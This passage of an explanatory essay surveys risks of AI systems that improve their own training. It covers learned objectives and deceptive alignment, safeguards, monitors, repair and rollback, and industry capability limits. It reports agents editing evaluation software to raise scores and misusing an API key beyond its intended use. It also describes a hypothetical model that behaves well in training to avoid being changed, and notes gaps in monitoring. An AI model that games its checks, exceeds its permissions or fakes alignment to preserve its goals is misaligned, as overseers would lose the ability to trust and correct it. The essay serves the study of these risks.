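The cheating agents were still pursuing the score that people had set for them. Training might also produce a model with a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use "optimizer" for any system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that best meet some objective. VeLO and Celo2 are learned optimizers in a different sense, since they compute weight updates. The argument runs as follows:

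1. Training favors models that behave well on the training tasks. It does not set a model's internal objective directly.
2. On varied tasks, a model that searches for good actions may do better than one that relies on fixed habits, so training may produce such a model.
3. Different internal objectives can lead to the same behavior in training. If every maze has a green exit, a model that wants to reach exits and one that wants to reach green things both score perfectly.
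4. When conditions change, the two objectives lead to different behavior, and the model may skillfully pursue the wrong one.

The most serious case would be a model that can detect that it is in training and behaves well to avoid being changed. A high score would then be weak evidence of its aims. A model could do this only if it had an objective that extends beyond the current task, could predict how training might change it, and expected a later chance to act differently. If such a model also chose its own training data, it could try to preserve its objective in the next version.

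A small update-rule network is unlikely to develop goals of its own. The tiny network that VeLO applies to each weight takes in little more than gradient statistics, and it has no obvious place to store information about the people running the experiment or a plan for after training. VeLO's larger network and DiscoRL's meta-network have more inputs and a memory, so they can learn rules that fail on new tasks, as VeLO did on large models, but a rule can fail this way even if the network has no goals.

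A capable language model that chooses its own training data comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Its training text includes descriptions of how companies train and test models. It can write code and work towards a goal for hours. In a loop like SEAL, the text it writes also determines how its weights will change.

The main disagreement is over whether training gives a model one stable objective. Language models often behave differently when a question is reworded, which suggests they have a collection of habits more than a single aim. But training agents on long tasks rewards them for sticking to a goal through many obstacles, which may make them more consistent over time.

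Ordinary reward hacking is enough to explain the PostTrainBench violations, since even the renamed functions helped to raise the assigned score. The violations therefore don't settle this question. Stronger evidence would be a model that repeatedly chose training data to move its successor towards some other preference, even though this lowered the score.

### Which safeguards work?

The most direct protection against cheating is to keep the evaluator and the system's permissions where the system can't change them. In early PostTrainBench runs, one agent edited the evaluation software to raise its score. Rank and colleagues responded with clearer instructions and the AI judge, which reduced cheating but didn't end it. A rule in a prompt works only if the agent remembers and follows it. If the OpenAI key had worked only inside the evaluation program, GPT-5.1 Codex Max could not have used it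 for anything else.

Tan and colleagues build this separation into their system. One component can change only the data, another only the harness and a third only the model, and the evaluator is separate from all three. This prevents tampering, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding public test questions online and training on them. Preventing that requires test questions the agent has never been able to see.

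Running safety tests after every accepted change can detect safety losses that a task score doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero's safety every ten steps and could see the decline during training. But small losses can go undetected. With 400 requests and about 64% safe answers, the score has a sampling error of about 2.4 points. If each update lowers the score by half a point, comparing each version with the previous one won't reveal the decline, yet 20 updates will lower the score by ten points. The test should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

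Repairing a loss seems harder than detecting it. Shao and colleagues tried giving one Absolute Zero model a short round of safety training, telling the coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules, and adding a safety reminder to a system that had rearranged its own workflow.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After self-modification | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
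| Memory | Harmful programming requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful programming requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory and workflow repairs recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Safety training recovered more, but the improvement was only 13 answers across 400 requests. These were simple repairs, and better ones may exist.

If someone has kept a version they know to be safe, they can roll back to it instead of repairing the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive recorded where each version came from, which helped the researchers trace the tampering. Shao and colleagues recommend logs that the system can't alter, clearly marked safe versions, and a tested rollback procedure. These are sensible engineering practices, though the paper doesn't test them. A rollback also can't undo what a system has already done outside the loop, such as sending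 someone private information.

A person can also decide whether a new version may replace the old one or train its successor. Shao and colleagues recommend human review of any attempt to change a system's basic goals or safety limits. In Tan and colleagues' system, a human expert can take over any of the roles that control the loop. Neither paper measures how often reviewers would catch a harmful change.

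The work of reviewing changes depends on how many the loop accepts. One person could have read all seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted in its main run. A reviewer can't read a weight update that way and has to rely on tests. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed uses an automatic score, with people auditing the results. Loops that rewrite their own evaluator with no human review are rare, and they are the ones where a bad change could also disable the check that should catch it.

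Monitoring can catch some harm after a change has passed review. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the assistant's written reasoning before its answer goes out. With one model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% that came from changed tools. A tool can leak information even when the reasoning before its use looks harmless.

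### Limits on the pace of progress

AI companies have set thresholds for their models' ability to automate AI research, and they promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "high" and "critical". A model reaches "high" when it helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher would. One way to reach "critical" is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

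Thresholds like these are useful only if someone can tell when a model crosses them. If a threshold requires a speed-up to last for months, no one can confirm that a model has crossed it until research has already accelerated. Even a detailed assessment can be uncertain: METR judged that Anthropic's models had "plausibly" passed an early warning threshold by July. A company that slows down alone may also fall behind competitors that don't.

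On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

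Shared limits require a common measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested pretraining loss, expressed as perplexity. Unlike a limit on compute, this measure also captures improvements in efficiency. A loop that found better training methods could greatly improve a model without using any more compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency improvements are a large part of the recent acceleration, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

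Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but objects to using pretraining loss as the basis for a limit. The reinforcement learning that loss leaves out can make a large difference. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's post, in which a lower loss and a higher capability index are better:

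| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

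Kaplan also points out that a company could change its reported loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Companies would then be cheating on the score, as agents do. A limit on loss could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves, and a single numerical limit would mean different things at different companies.

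Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside loss, so the disagreement is partly about how much to rely on loss. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A direct measure of that speed-up would be the most relevant to systems that improve their own training, but METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to obtain.
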